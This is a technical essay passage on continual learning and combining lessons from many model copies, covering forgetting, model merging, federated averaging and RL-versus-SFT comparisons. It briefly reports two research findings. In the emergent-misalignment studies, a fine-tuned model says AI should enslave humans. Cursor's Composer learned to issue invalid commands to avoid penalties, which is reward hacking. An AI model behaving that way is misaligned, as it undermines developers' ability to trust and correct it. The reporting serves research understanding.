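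Three months later, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained a larger, 30-billion-weight model on a wider range of tasks. They qualified the earlier claim, reporting that a well-designed sequence greatly reduces forgetting but that skills still drift as the number of training environments grows. RL with automatically checked answers often shortened the model's reasoning, which could lower its mathematics scores. Training on human preferences could weaken instruction-following, and adding other domains to the long-document training stage lowered scores on unrelated tests.

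Yang and colleagues also reversed the order that had worked before. They trained on instructions first and human preferences later, because with their new data and reward model the preference stage hardly affected instruction-following. They concluded that no order is best for all models. This is discouraging for a collective, because even the seven stages in the new sequence could be arranged in 5,040 ways, and a collective may have thousands of jobs whose lessons arrive whenever the work is done.

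To restore skills lost in the early stages, Yang and colleagues added a stage of distillation from three teachers, each a saved version of the same model. The teacher for mathematics was the version from before any RL, so two stages of training on other work had not produced a better one for that subject. In a run on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, back to the teacher's level. A developer who keeps old versions of a model can therefore recover a lost skill quickly, but has to notice the loss first and know which version was best at each task.

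### When a network stops learning

Catastrophic forgetting affects old skills, but long training can also damage a network's ability to learn new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a sequence of thousands of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of pictures apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a network without any middle layers, even though the tasks had not become harder. More of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, and its weights had grown large, so each training step changed its behaviour less.

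No penalty held these weights in place, so the decline has a different cause from the stiffness that builds up under EWC. Dohare and colleagues prevented it by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. Their networks were small and started from random weights, and large pretrained models may be less prone to the decline. A company could also avoid the problem by periodically returning to an early version of the model and retraining it on all the stored lessons together, though this would take more computation with every added lesson.

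Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to the task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause the harm. Later in 2025, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reported the same effect from bad medical, financial and sports advice, in models with as few as half a billion weights. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by researchers at OpenAI, found that further training on a few hundred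 harmless examples could largely undo it. A collective that learns from one copy's careless work could therefore behave worse in unrelated work, and tests of its old skills might not detect the change.

### Products that learn from live use

A few companies already update a shared model using data from its deployed copies. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. A simplified version of its reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the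 next training step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement came from withholding bad suggestions. This is the closest existing match to Hinton's picture of thousands of copies learning as one. However, all the copies do the same small job, so their lessons differ by programmer and project but hardly at all by kind of work.

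Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle of about five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of use into reward signals, and the new version must pass tests for lost skills before release. In a comparison on live users, edits remained in the code 2.3% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

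Rapid sharing also spreads bad lessons. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of edits fell until the developers changed the reward.

Composer does a wider range of work than Tab but is deliberately limited to software. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of a talk with Cursor's Federico Cassano, this is because a model's weights have finite capacity, and using all of it for software engineering makes the model better at the job and cheaper to run. Jackson and colleagues are now exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and types of work.

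## Merging the weights of copies trained apart

Cursor sends data from all its copies to one training run. A company could instead let each copy train alone on its own job and then combine the weights by arithmetic. Merging takes very little computation and no training data, so the company could also merge specialist models that other people have published. But averaging two unrelated neural networks usually produces a useless one, so whether merging works depends on how the copies are related.

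### When the average of two networks works

Suppose a network has two units. Each unit multiplies the input $x$ by its own weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. With weights of 1 and −1, it computes the absolute value of $x$. With weights of −1 and 1 it does the same, because the units have only swapped places. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives 0 and 0, so the merged network always outputs zero.

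Large networks that start from different random weights have the same problem, with thousands of units in every layer. Copies of one model begin with their units in the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to rearrange them. Researchers call two networks linearly mode connected if the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. According to *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), Frankle and colleagues found that networks that share part of their training can be averaged without losing accuracy, and Neyshabur and colleagues found that accuracy can collapse when networks share none of it. Copies of a language model share its original training, so they usually belong to the first group.

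For a collective, though, a connected region is only a minimum requirement. Averaging the weights of a coding specialist and a law specialist halves the changes each made in training, so the merged model may be fluent but have lost much of what both specialists learned.

Merging is as good as joint training when each copy makes a single pass over its data with full-batch gradient descent. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) cite a proof by Zhou and colleagues that each copy's task vector is then exactly the negative gradient of its loss, multiplied by the step size. Adding these task vectors is therefore the same as taking one joint training step, but the equivalence weakens with every further pass.

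### Task arithmetic and TIES

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the simplest general method, task arithmetic, which is the merging formula from the start, $\theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$. Developers usually choose $\lambda$ by trying several values on held-out data. Suppose a model has three weights and two specialists, with task vectors

$$\tau_A = (0.9,\,-0.1,\,0.4), \qquad \tau_B = (-0.5,\,0.6,\,0.2)$$

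With $\lambda = 1/2$, task arithmetic is plain averaging and changes the starting weights by (0.2, 0.25, 0.3). One kind of damage appears in the second weight, which specialist B raised by 0.6 and A hardly changed. The average raises it by only 0.25, less than half of B's change. The specialists changed the first weight in opposite directions, so their changes mostly cancel out.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues designed TIES (short for "trim, elect sign and merge") to deal with both problems. It has three steps:

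1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries and setting the others to zero. Keeping two entries of each gives (0.9, 0, 0.4) and (−0.5, 0.6, 0).
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the trimmed entries. The sums are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, so all three signs are positive.
3. Merge by averaging only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign. The result is (0.9, 0.6, 0.4), which the developer can scale by $\lambda$ before adding it to the starting weights.

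TIES keeps B's change to the second weight in full but discards its change to the first, leaving the merged model 1.4 away from B's value for that weight instead of 0.7. How much this harms performance on B's task depends on how much the task relies on that weight, which the size of the change indicates only roughly. The trimming step alone is fairly safe. In a test on eleven specialists, keeping only the largest 20% of each one's changes barely affected performance.

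Fisher merging, an older method, estimates each weight's importance directly. It averages the specialists' weights in proportion to their Fisher information, which EWC uses to decide how strongly to hold each weight in place. Fisher merging did worse than TIES in tests by Yadav, Tam and colleagues. The table shows average accuracy on language tasks for two sizes of T5, a Google text model, and on image tasks for two sizes of a vision transformer (ViT). Every merging method except plain averaging used held-out data, either for tuning or to estimate importance.

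| Method | T5-Base | T5-Large | ViT-B/32 (smaller) | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, each at its own task | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| One model trained jointly | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| Plain averaging | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Fisher merging | 68.9 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 82.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

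Joint training came within two points of the specialists on every task, so one network of this size can do them all. Even with TIES, the merged models scored 7 to 15 points below joint training. The merging therefore caused this loss, not conflicting answers or a lack of capacity.

Tuning also matters for task arithmetic. With a standard value of $\lambda = 0.4$ and no held-out data, it scored only 60.4 on the smaller ViT, worse than plain averaging.

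### What each additional specialist adds

A collective would have far more than two specialists to merge. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, studied how the loss changes as the number grows. They trained specialists in nine domains (five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming) from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Then they evaluated 10,866 merged models, made with four methods, and fitted the expected loss for a model of size $N$ and a random choice of $k$ specialists:

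$$\mathbb{E}[L] = L_\infty(N) + \frac{A(N)}{k+b}$$

$L_\infty(N)$ is the loss that remains however many specialists the developer merges, $A(N)$ measures how much merging more of them can help, and $b$ is a small correction. Larger models had a lower $L_\infty$. Most of the gain came from the first five or six specialists. If $b$ is zero, merging five specialists gives 90% of the improvement over a single specialist that merging nine would give.

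The formula follows from a short calculation that treats each task vector as the sum of a part common to all the specialists and a part of its own. Averaging $k$ task vectors preserves the common part, while the variance of the averaged individual parts falls as $1/k$. Because the loss curves upwards, this variance adds a proportional penalty. As $k$ grows, the merged model therefore approaches one that has learned only the common part and lost the individual parts, which a collective also needs.

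A model with one weight illustrates how the loss differs between jobs inside and outside the merge. Suppose each job has its own best value for the weight, and the loss is the squared distance from that value. The best values have a variance of 1 across jobs, each specialist reaches its own best value exactly, and the merged model averages the weights of $k$ specialists chosen at random. Its expected loss is $1 - 1/k$ on the jobs of those specialists and $1 + 1/k$ on a job outside the merge.

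| Specialists merged | Loss on other jobs | Loss on the specialists' own jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 0.89 |

The same merge can look like steady progress by one measure and steady decline by another. Both losses approach 1. If the starting model was 2 away from the mean, its loss was 5, so merging still greatly improves on it.

Wang, Gu and colleagues averaged the loss over all nine domains, including those whose specialists were not yet in the merge, so part of the improvement came from adding specialists for more of the tested domains. The specialists also had a lot in common because they all learned from solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1. These results are good evidence that merging can pass on what the specialists all learned, but they don't show how much each specialist's own skill declined.

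### When merging collapses

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, measured this decline by comparing merged models with each specialist at its own task. In one test, they trained one specialist on each of eight short language tasks and merged them all. Plain averaging of 7-billion-weight Qwen models lowered accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but it lowered accuracy at recognising duplicate questions from 88.0% to 63.2%, and at identifying what a pronoun refers to from 78.9% to 19.7%.

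They also formed 25 random groups of eight published LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, another language model. In two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its specialist's score. Only one group kept every task within 10%. Which tasks were in the group mattered far more than the merging method, although one method, DARE, did much worse than the others on several models. (DARE drops a random fraction of each task vector's entries and scales up the rest.)

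Some of this loss may be shallow. The pronoun test has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score of 19.7% suggests a wrong answer format or a systematic bias more than ignorance. On duplicate questions, all five merging methods scored exactly 63.2%, as a model might if it always gave the same answer. A little more training might repair such faults, much as replaying about seven examples per task did in sequential training, but Cao and colleagues did not test this.

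They found that two specialists tended to merge badly if their hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a network computes between input and output, were very different on the same inputs. Four measures of conflict between the task vectors, including how often their signs disagreed, showed no significant relationship with the damage. This weakens the rationale for TIES, which resolves such sign disagreements. A developer needs only five inputs from each task to check the hidden states before merging. In one group, replacing the most incompatible specialist reduced the worst loss from 71% to less than 20%, though a collective cannot simply drop the jobs that are hard to combine.

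Cao and colleagues also derive a theoretical limit. If two specialists' hidden states lie a distance $\Delta$ apart, any single model's hidden states must lie at least $\Delta/2$ from one of them. This is correct, but it does not limit performance as strictly as the paper suggests. A merged model needs to match the law specialist only on legal inputs and the coding specialist only on code, and it can perform well with hidden states unlike either specialist's. The jointly trained models in Yadav, Tam and colleagues' table show that one network can nearly match all its specialists.

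### Other baselines, other conclusions

*Why Do More Experts Fail?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of saturation, merged 2 to 10 LoRA specialists using GENOME and Model Swarms, two methods that search for a good combination. With Model Swarms, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 10.1 with two specialists to 16.2 with four, then fell to 15.0 with ten. But scores varied by about a point between random seeds, so the later decline may be due to chance. On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, the average score was highest with all ten. The results are better evidence of an early plateau on several tests than of a general decline.

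Wang, Xu and colleagues explain the plateau with a formula for the variance of the merged weights. If every specialist's weights have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two specialists have correlation $\rho$, averaging $n$ of them gives

$$\sigma^2_{\text{merged}} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

This has the same $1/n$ shape as the scaling law and levels off at $\sigma^2\rho$. But it describes how widely the weights spread, and the link between that spread and accuracy is an assumption.

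Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, asked whether merging a random collection of public models can improve the model they all came from. For each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights, they took 12 fine-tuned versions from the website Hugging Face and tested merges on 16 general benchmarks. Only a quarter of the individual versions beat their starting model, and the average across all versions was 1.1 points lower than the starting models' scores.

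| Versions merged | Task arithmetic, change from starting model | TIES, change from starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.11 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +0.14 |
| 8 | +0.87 | +0.17 |
| 12 | +1.02 | +0.13 |

Task arithmetic kept improving on average, while TIES stayed close to the starting model. The settings explain much of this difference. Hitit and colleagues' software divided the summed task vectors by their number, so "task arithmetic" here was really averaging. The task vectors were almost at right angles to one another. If twelve such vectors have equal length, their average is only 29% as long as each one ($1/\sqrt{12}$) and contains one twelfth of each specialist's change. Averaging therefore removed most of what made the individual versions worse and left a small common improvement. For TIES, Hitit and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.1$ because accuracy fell steadily at higher values,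 but such a small factor could hardly move the merged model from its starting point.

This also explains why the ranking of the two methods reversed. Yadav, Tam and colleagues wanted to preserve strong, separate skills, and TIES protects large changes from dilution. But dilution helped on the general benchmarks that Hitit and colleagues used. Neither result shows that one method is better for a collective, where the goal would be to preserve separate skills without harming general ones.

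Hitit and colleagues also merged three medical and three mathematical versions of a Qwen model. The six-way merge did about as well on each subject as a merge of only that subject's three versions, so adding an unrelated field did little harm. The comparison doesn't show how much of each version's skill the three-way merges had already lost.

Merging works better with larger models by most measures. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran 384 merging experiments on Google's PaLM-2 models with 1 to 64 billion weights. Larger models were easier to merge, more specialists could be combined, and the differences between merging methods shrank. Specialists merged better if their starting model had learned to follow instructions. Merges of eight large specialists often did better than a jointly trained model on kinds of task that no specialist had been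 trained on. A collective could therefore gain general ability from merging even while losing some of the specific skills its copies were trained in.

### Better specialists can merge worse

Horoi and colleagues found that training each specialist until it stops improving can harm the merged model. They fine-tuned the smaller ViT on eight image tasks for different numbers of steps, then merged specialists that had trained for the same number.

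| | 256 steps | 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Merged with task arithmetic | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| Merged with TIES | 75.8 | 73.8 |
| Merged with DARE | 72.6 | 69.6 |

Horoi and colleagues report that stopping early added about 3 points for all three methods, though the scores they list for TIES differ by only 2. The pattern was similar for T5 models with up to 3 billion weights. Longer training did more harm with LoRA adapters. On the image tasks, TIES scored 66.9 with adapters trained for 128 steps and 50.7 with adapters trained for 2,048. Only plain averaging of fully fine-tuned models did not get worse with longer training, but its scores were low throughout.

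To find out why, Horoi and colleagues ranked the training examples by how wrong the model was about them early in training. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the total loss and so dominated the rest of training. They also trained many specialists with and without particular examples. Including a hard example raised the model's confidence in its correct answer by 0.21 after 256 steps and by 0.45 after 2,048, while for easy examples the difference was never more than 0.01. Late training therefore consisted largely of memorising unusual cases one by one.

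Merging then lost much of what the specialists had memorised. Of the training examples that the specialists got right and the merged model got wrong, more than half were among the hardest 30%. Over the same period, the task vectors overlapped more and differed in sign more often. Leaving the hardest examples out of training made the merged models worse.

This is bad for a collective because merging first erases the unusual cases, such as one client's odd requirements, which a copy can often learn only on the job. Common patterns survive better, but the collective may already have them from another copy or the original training.

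However, stopping early can make specialists easier to merge without making them worse. Horoi and colleagues stopped training each T5 specialist when its accuracy on held-out data had not improved for five checks in a row, which took 485 steps on average. These specialists scored 82.3, about the same as the 82.0 scored by specialists trained for 2,048 steps. After merging with TIES, the early-stopped specialists scored 76.9, compared with 72.2 for those trained longer.

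### Preparing specialists for the merge

Fine-tuning on one task does not limit how the model changes on inputs from other tasks. In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by adding the full task vectors of seven other image specialists to the weights of a specialist that read house numbers in photographs with 97.6% accuracy. The house-number specialist's accuracy dropped to 41.0%, although its weights still included its own full task vector.

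Their remedy is to adapt each specialist before merging. On inputs from its own task, the adapted specialist learns to match the original specialist. On inputs from every other task, it learns to match the starting model. With $f(x;\theta)$ for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the possible outputs, the loss for specialist $i$ of $N$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim i}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x;\theta_i)\,\|\,f(x;\theta_0+\tau)\big)+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim j}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x;\theta_0)\,\|\,f(x;\theta_0+\tau)\big)$$

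Training begins with $\tau = \tau_i$ and changes only $\tau$. When Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues added the seven adapted task vectors to the house-number specialist, its accuracy fell only to 94.9%.

The next table shows how well merging adapted specialists worked as the number of image tasks grew. The best merges used newer methods than TIES. The table leaves out one method that adds a correction module for each task, because the resulting model no longer has a single set of weights for all tasks.

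| | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ViT, specialists | 92.8 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Smaller ViT, task arithmetic | 71.1 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| Smaller ViT, best merge after adaptation | 89.8 | 83.7 | 82.1 |
| Larger ViT, specialists | 95.8 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| Larger ViT, task arithmetic | 84.8 | 79.6 | 74.0 |
| Larger ViT, best merge after adaptation | 95.2 | 91.7 | 91.3 |

As tasks were added, the shortfall against the specialists grew from 3.0 to 9.2 points in the smaller model and from 0.6 to 3.4 in the larger one. A good method and a larger network greatly reduce the shortfall, but it still grows with the number of tasks, and a collective may have thousands of tasks.

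On language models, the best adapted merge beat the specialists on average, mostly because of one safety test. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues merged five specialists based on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, for following instructions, code, mathematics, safety and multilingual reasoning. The specialists averaged 66.5, the best merge without adaptation 66.0, and the best with adaptation 68.9. About three quarters of the gain over the specialists came from the safety test, where the safety specialist was a weak baseline. It scored 84.6, while every merge in the comparison, with or without adaptation, scored at least 89. On the other four tests, the best merge and the specialists had similar scores.

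Adaptation gives up some of merging's advantages because it requires gathering inputs from every task in one place, though not the correct answers. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues mostly used the test inputs, which could have inflated the results. When they used separate validation inputs in one of the image experiments, the gain from adaptation was 2.6 points instead of 3.3, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on using the test inputs.

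The second part of the loss trains each specialist to have no effect outside its own task. This prevents harm to other tasks, but it also suppresses any help that training on code might have given to mathematics. When two tasks have much in common, leaving this part out might work better.

Most specialists in these controlled experiments learned by imitation, and specialists trained with RL may merge differently. After merging, the model can also serve as a teacher or a starting point for distillation.

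### Averaging repeatedly during training

A live collective could average its copies' weights every night instead of once at the end. This is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017 for training on data that stays on people's phones. In each round, a server sends the current weights to all the copies, each copy takes one or more training steps on its own data, and the server averages the resulting weights. With one step per round, this is the same procedure developers use to split a training run across chips, and with a single very long round, it is ordinary weight merging.

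The number of steps between averages matters when the copies have different data. Take two copies with one weight and the losses from the earlier example of unequal gradients, $L_1 = (\theta-1)^2$ and $L_2 = 9(\theta+1)^2$, whose total is lowest at $\theta = -0.8$. If each copy trains to completion between averages, the first ends at 1 and the second at −1, so the server computes an average of 0. The next round starts at 0 and ends at 0 again. The second copy's steeper loss no longer counts for more, because both copies have had time to reach their own best values. Researchers call this pull towards each copy's own solution client drift. With a step size of 0.05, the rounds settle at the following values:

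| Steps between averages | Final value of $\theta$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 3.6 |
| 5 | −0.42 | 5.1 |
| 20 | −0.06 | 9.0 |
| Very many | 0.00 | 10.0 |

Additional rounds don't help, because each of these values is stable. Smaller steps reduce the drift, but they also slow down the learning.

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *SCAFFOLD*. Each copy stores an estimate $c_i$ of its own gradient, and the server stores the average $c$ of these estimates. During local training, a copy subtracts its own usual direction and adds everyone's:

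$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla L_i(\theta) - c_i + c\big)$$

At $\theta = -0.8$, the gradients in the example are −3.6 and 3.6, and their average is zero. Without the correction, the first copy would move right and the second left as soon as they trained alone. The correction makes the first copy's gradient −3.6 + 3.6 + 0 = 0, and the second's is also zero, so both copies stay at the best joint value however many steps they take.

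SCAFFOLD therefore removes the error that comes from averaging too rarely, but not the conflict between the jobs. At −0.8, the first copy's loss is still 3.24, as in joint training. For each copy, the method must also store a vector as large as the model, which takes 14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at two bytes each. If a copy takes part only occasionally, its estimate becomes outdated.

Drift can be severe in real networks. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) gave each device examples of only one class, such as pictures of a single kind of object. Accuracy fell by up to 55% compared with ordinary training. Giving every device the same small dataset, equal to 5% of the total data, raised accuracy on one image benchmark by about 30%. This is a form of replay, because each copy also trains on examples of the classes that the other copies learn. The test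 is harsher than the conditions most collectives would face, because a copy that sees only one class can reduce its loss by giving the same answer every time.

For language models, infrequent averaging has worked much better. In *DiLoCo*, by Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), eight groups of chips trained separately for 500 steps at a time. A server then averaged their weight changes and applied the average with momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier rounds. The resulting model was as good as one trained with an exchange after every step, but required 500 times less communication. The method also worked well when each group trained on a different cluster of web text. In a follow-up on scaling laws, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) reported that, when well tuned, DiLoCo does better relative to ordinary training as models grow.

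Copies can train separately for hundreds of steps and still combine their weights with little or no drop in performance. But all of DiLoCo's copies trained on the same task, predicting the next token of general text, and the tests measured their average success at it. Training one copy on legal work for a month and another on programming makes their weights differ in more lasting ways than training them on two clusters of web pages, and a merged model with a good average loss could still be poor at legal work.

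## Why reinforcement learning interferes less than imitation

Most of the specialists in the merging experiments learned by imitation, but RL seems to damage other skills less. NVIDIA's RL stages caused far less forgetting than sequential SFT did on TRACE, though the two used different models and tasks. Several groups have compared SFT and RL on the same model.

### The two gradients

Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ when it receives prompt $x$. The gradients of the two losses are

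$$\nabla L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{teacher}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \nabla L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

SFT trains on answers from a teacher (a person or another model) and weights them all equally, while RL trains on the model's own answers and weights each in proportion to its advantage $A$.

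Suppose a model gets a tax question wrong half the time. In 40% of its attempts it gives the right answer in a short paragraph, and in 10% it gives the right answer in a table. The teacher always uses tables, so SFT trains the model to use a table every time. A reward for correct answers doesn't distinguish between paragraphs and tables. If RL removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in proportion, the model ends up with 80% paragraphs and 20% tables.

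Both models now always answer correctly, but the KL divergence of the new answer distribution from the original is ln 2 (0.69) after RL and ln 10 (2.30) after SFT. SFT has also changed a habit unrelated to correctness, and that change may carry over to other tasks.

### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved that, under idealised conditions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model, even without a penalty for moving away from it. Each step only reweights answers that the model already gives, so training does not push it towards a distant solution.

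They then trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings to compare SFT and RL at equal success on the new task. RL left the scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged. SFT reached the same success only by losing old skills, most sharply after training on mathematics. They ran the same comparison on a robot model with 7 billion weights. They trained it to pick up a can, then tested it on opening and closing drawers, and RL again preserved more of the old skill.

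Shenfeld and colleagues studied what determines forgetting in a small network that could classify pictures of clothing and tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 4, so the network could answer perfectly in many different ways. The KL divergence between the starting network and the trained one, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. A developer could therefore estimate forgetting without data from the old tasks. In the language models, the same measure accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

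Two further tests suggest that distance from the starting model matters more than the choice of algorithm. In the small network, SFT on the perfect labels closest to the starting model's answers caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also did about as well as RL. So imitation can cause little forgetting if the examples are close to what the model would already write.

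The proof and the measurements use the KL divergence in opposite directions. RL minimises the divergence of the new model from the old, while the best predictor was the divergence of the old from the new. The difference hardly matters in the small network, because the direction that RL minimises also accounted for 93% of the variation.

### Why the samples have to be fresh

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested which part of RL prevents forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solving Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A larger Llama model wrote the SFT answers. The table shows results for the 8-billion-weight Llama model, in percentage points. The loss is the average drop in score on tasks the model wasn't trained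 on, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Training method | MMLU gain | Loss elsewhere | Countdown gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| REINFORCE | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| GRPO | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Training with REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that doesn't compare each answer with the others in its group, caused as little forgetting as GRPO, though it also taught the model much less on Countdown. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore credit the on-policy data for the low forgetting. Imitation also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. The same Llama model's answers beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons before training, in none after SFT on Countdown, and in 42.0% after RL.

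The data have to stay on-policy as the model changes. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights lost 14.0 points on other tasks after SFT on correct MMLU answers it had written before training, compared with 0.5 after GRPO. By the argument about tables and paragraphs, those answers should have caused the least forgetting. But the proof concerns the full range of correct answers, and this training set had at most five per prompt, so repeated training may have drawn the model towards those particular answers. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting.

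This matters for a collective whose copies train separately, because each copy's records are off-policy for the shared model. Chen and colleagues put other agents' experience in the same category as internet text, and consider both less safe to learn from. Frequent updates like Cursor's therefore have an advantage besides speed, since they keep the data closer to on-policy.

Chen and colleagues also found a link between KL divergence and forgetting, but it was weaker, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models and methods. KL divergence is therefore a useful warning of forgetting but doesn't fully explain it. For the small Qwen model on MMLU, for example, SFT on the larger model's answers produced about three times as much KL divergence as SFT on the small model's own answers (9.2 compared with 3.0), but the model lost slightly fewer points on other tasks (11.9 compared with 14.0).

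### What cancels when advantages add up to zero

GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group of answers, and in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu and colleagues argue that this reduces interference. Let $s_k$ be $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$, the direction that makes answer $k$ more probable, and split it into the group's average $\bar s$ and a remainder $\delta_k$. For a group of $G$ answers,

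$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k s_k = \bar s\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k + \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k\delta_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k\delta_k$$

When two of four answers are right and two are wrong, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so any component that all four gradients share cancels. SFT has no negative weights, so the shared component remains, and it might include a push towards the teacher's style that affects every task. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the inner product between two tasks' gradients. This limit depends on the full length of the gradients in SFT, but in RL it depends only on the length of what is left after the shared component is removed.

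The algebra is correct, but the cancellation is probably not the main cause. Since probabilities always add up to one, answers sampled from the model itself satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

On-policy answers therefore have no common direction on average, and the zero sum removes only what a small group shares by chance. Without subtracting a baseline, rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones give a noisier gradient that points the same way on average, which fits the results for REINFORCE. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that RL on right answers alone caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO, while a method that learned from both right and wrong answers by other models caused roughly as much as SFT.

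### Four domains in sequence

Zhu and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, science, code, and logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They trained LoRA adapters either on all four domains at once or on one domain after another.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
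| SFT, all at once | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT, in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| RL, all at once | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| RL, in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

In the paper's headline result, SFT in stages left the model 23.1% below its starting level, while RL in stages raised it by 24.9%. Both figures are averages of the relative changes in four domains. Under SFT, logic fell by 71%, while the other three domains fell by about 7% on average, and the fall in code was well within the margin of error. Without logic, SFT's average decline is much smaller, though the difference between SFT and RL is still clear.

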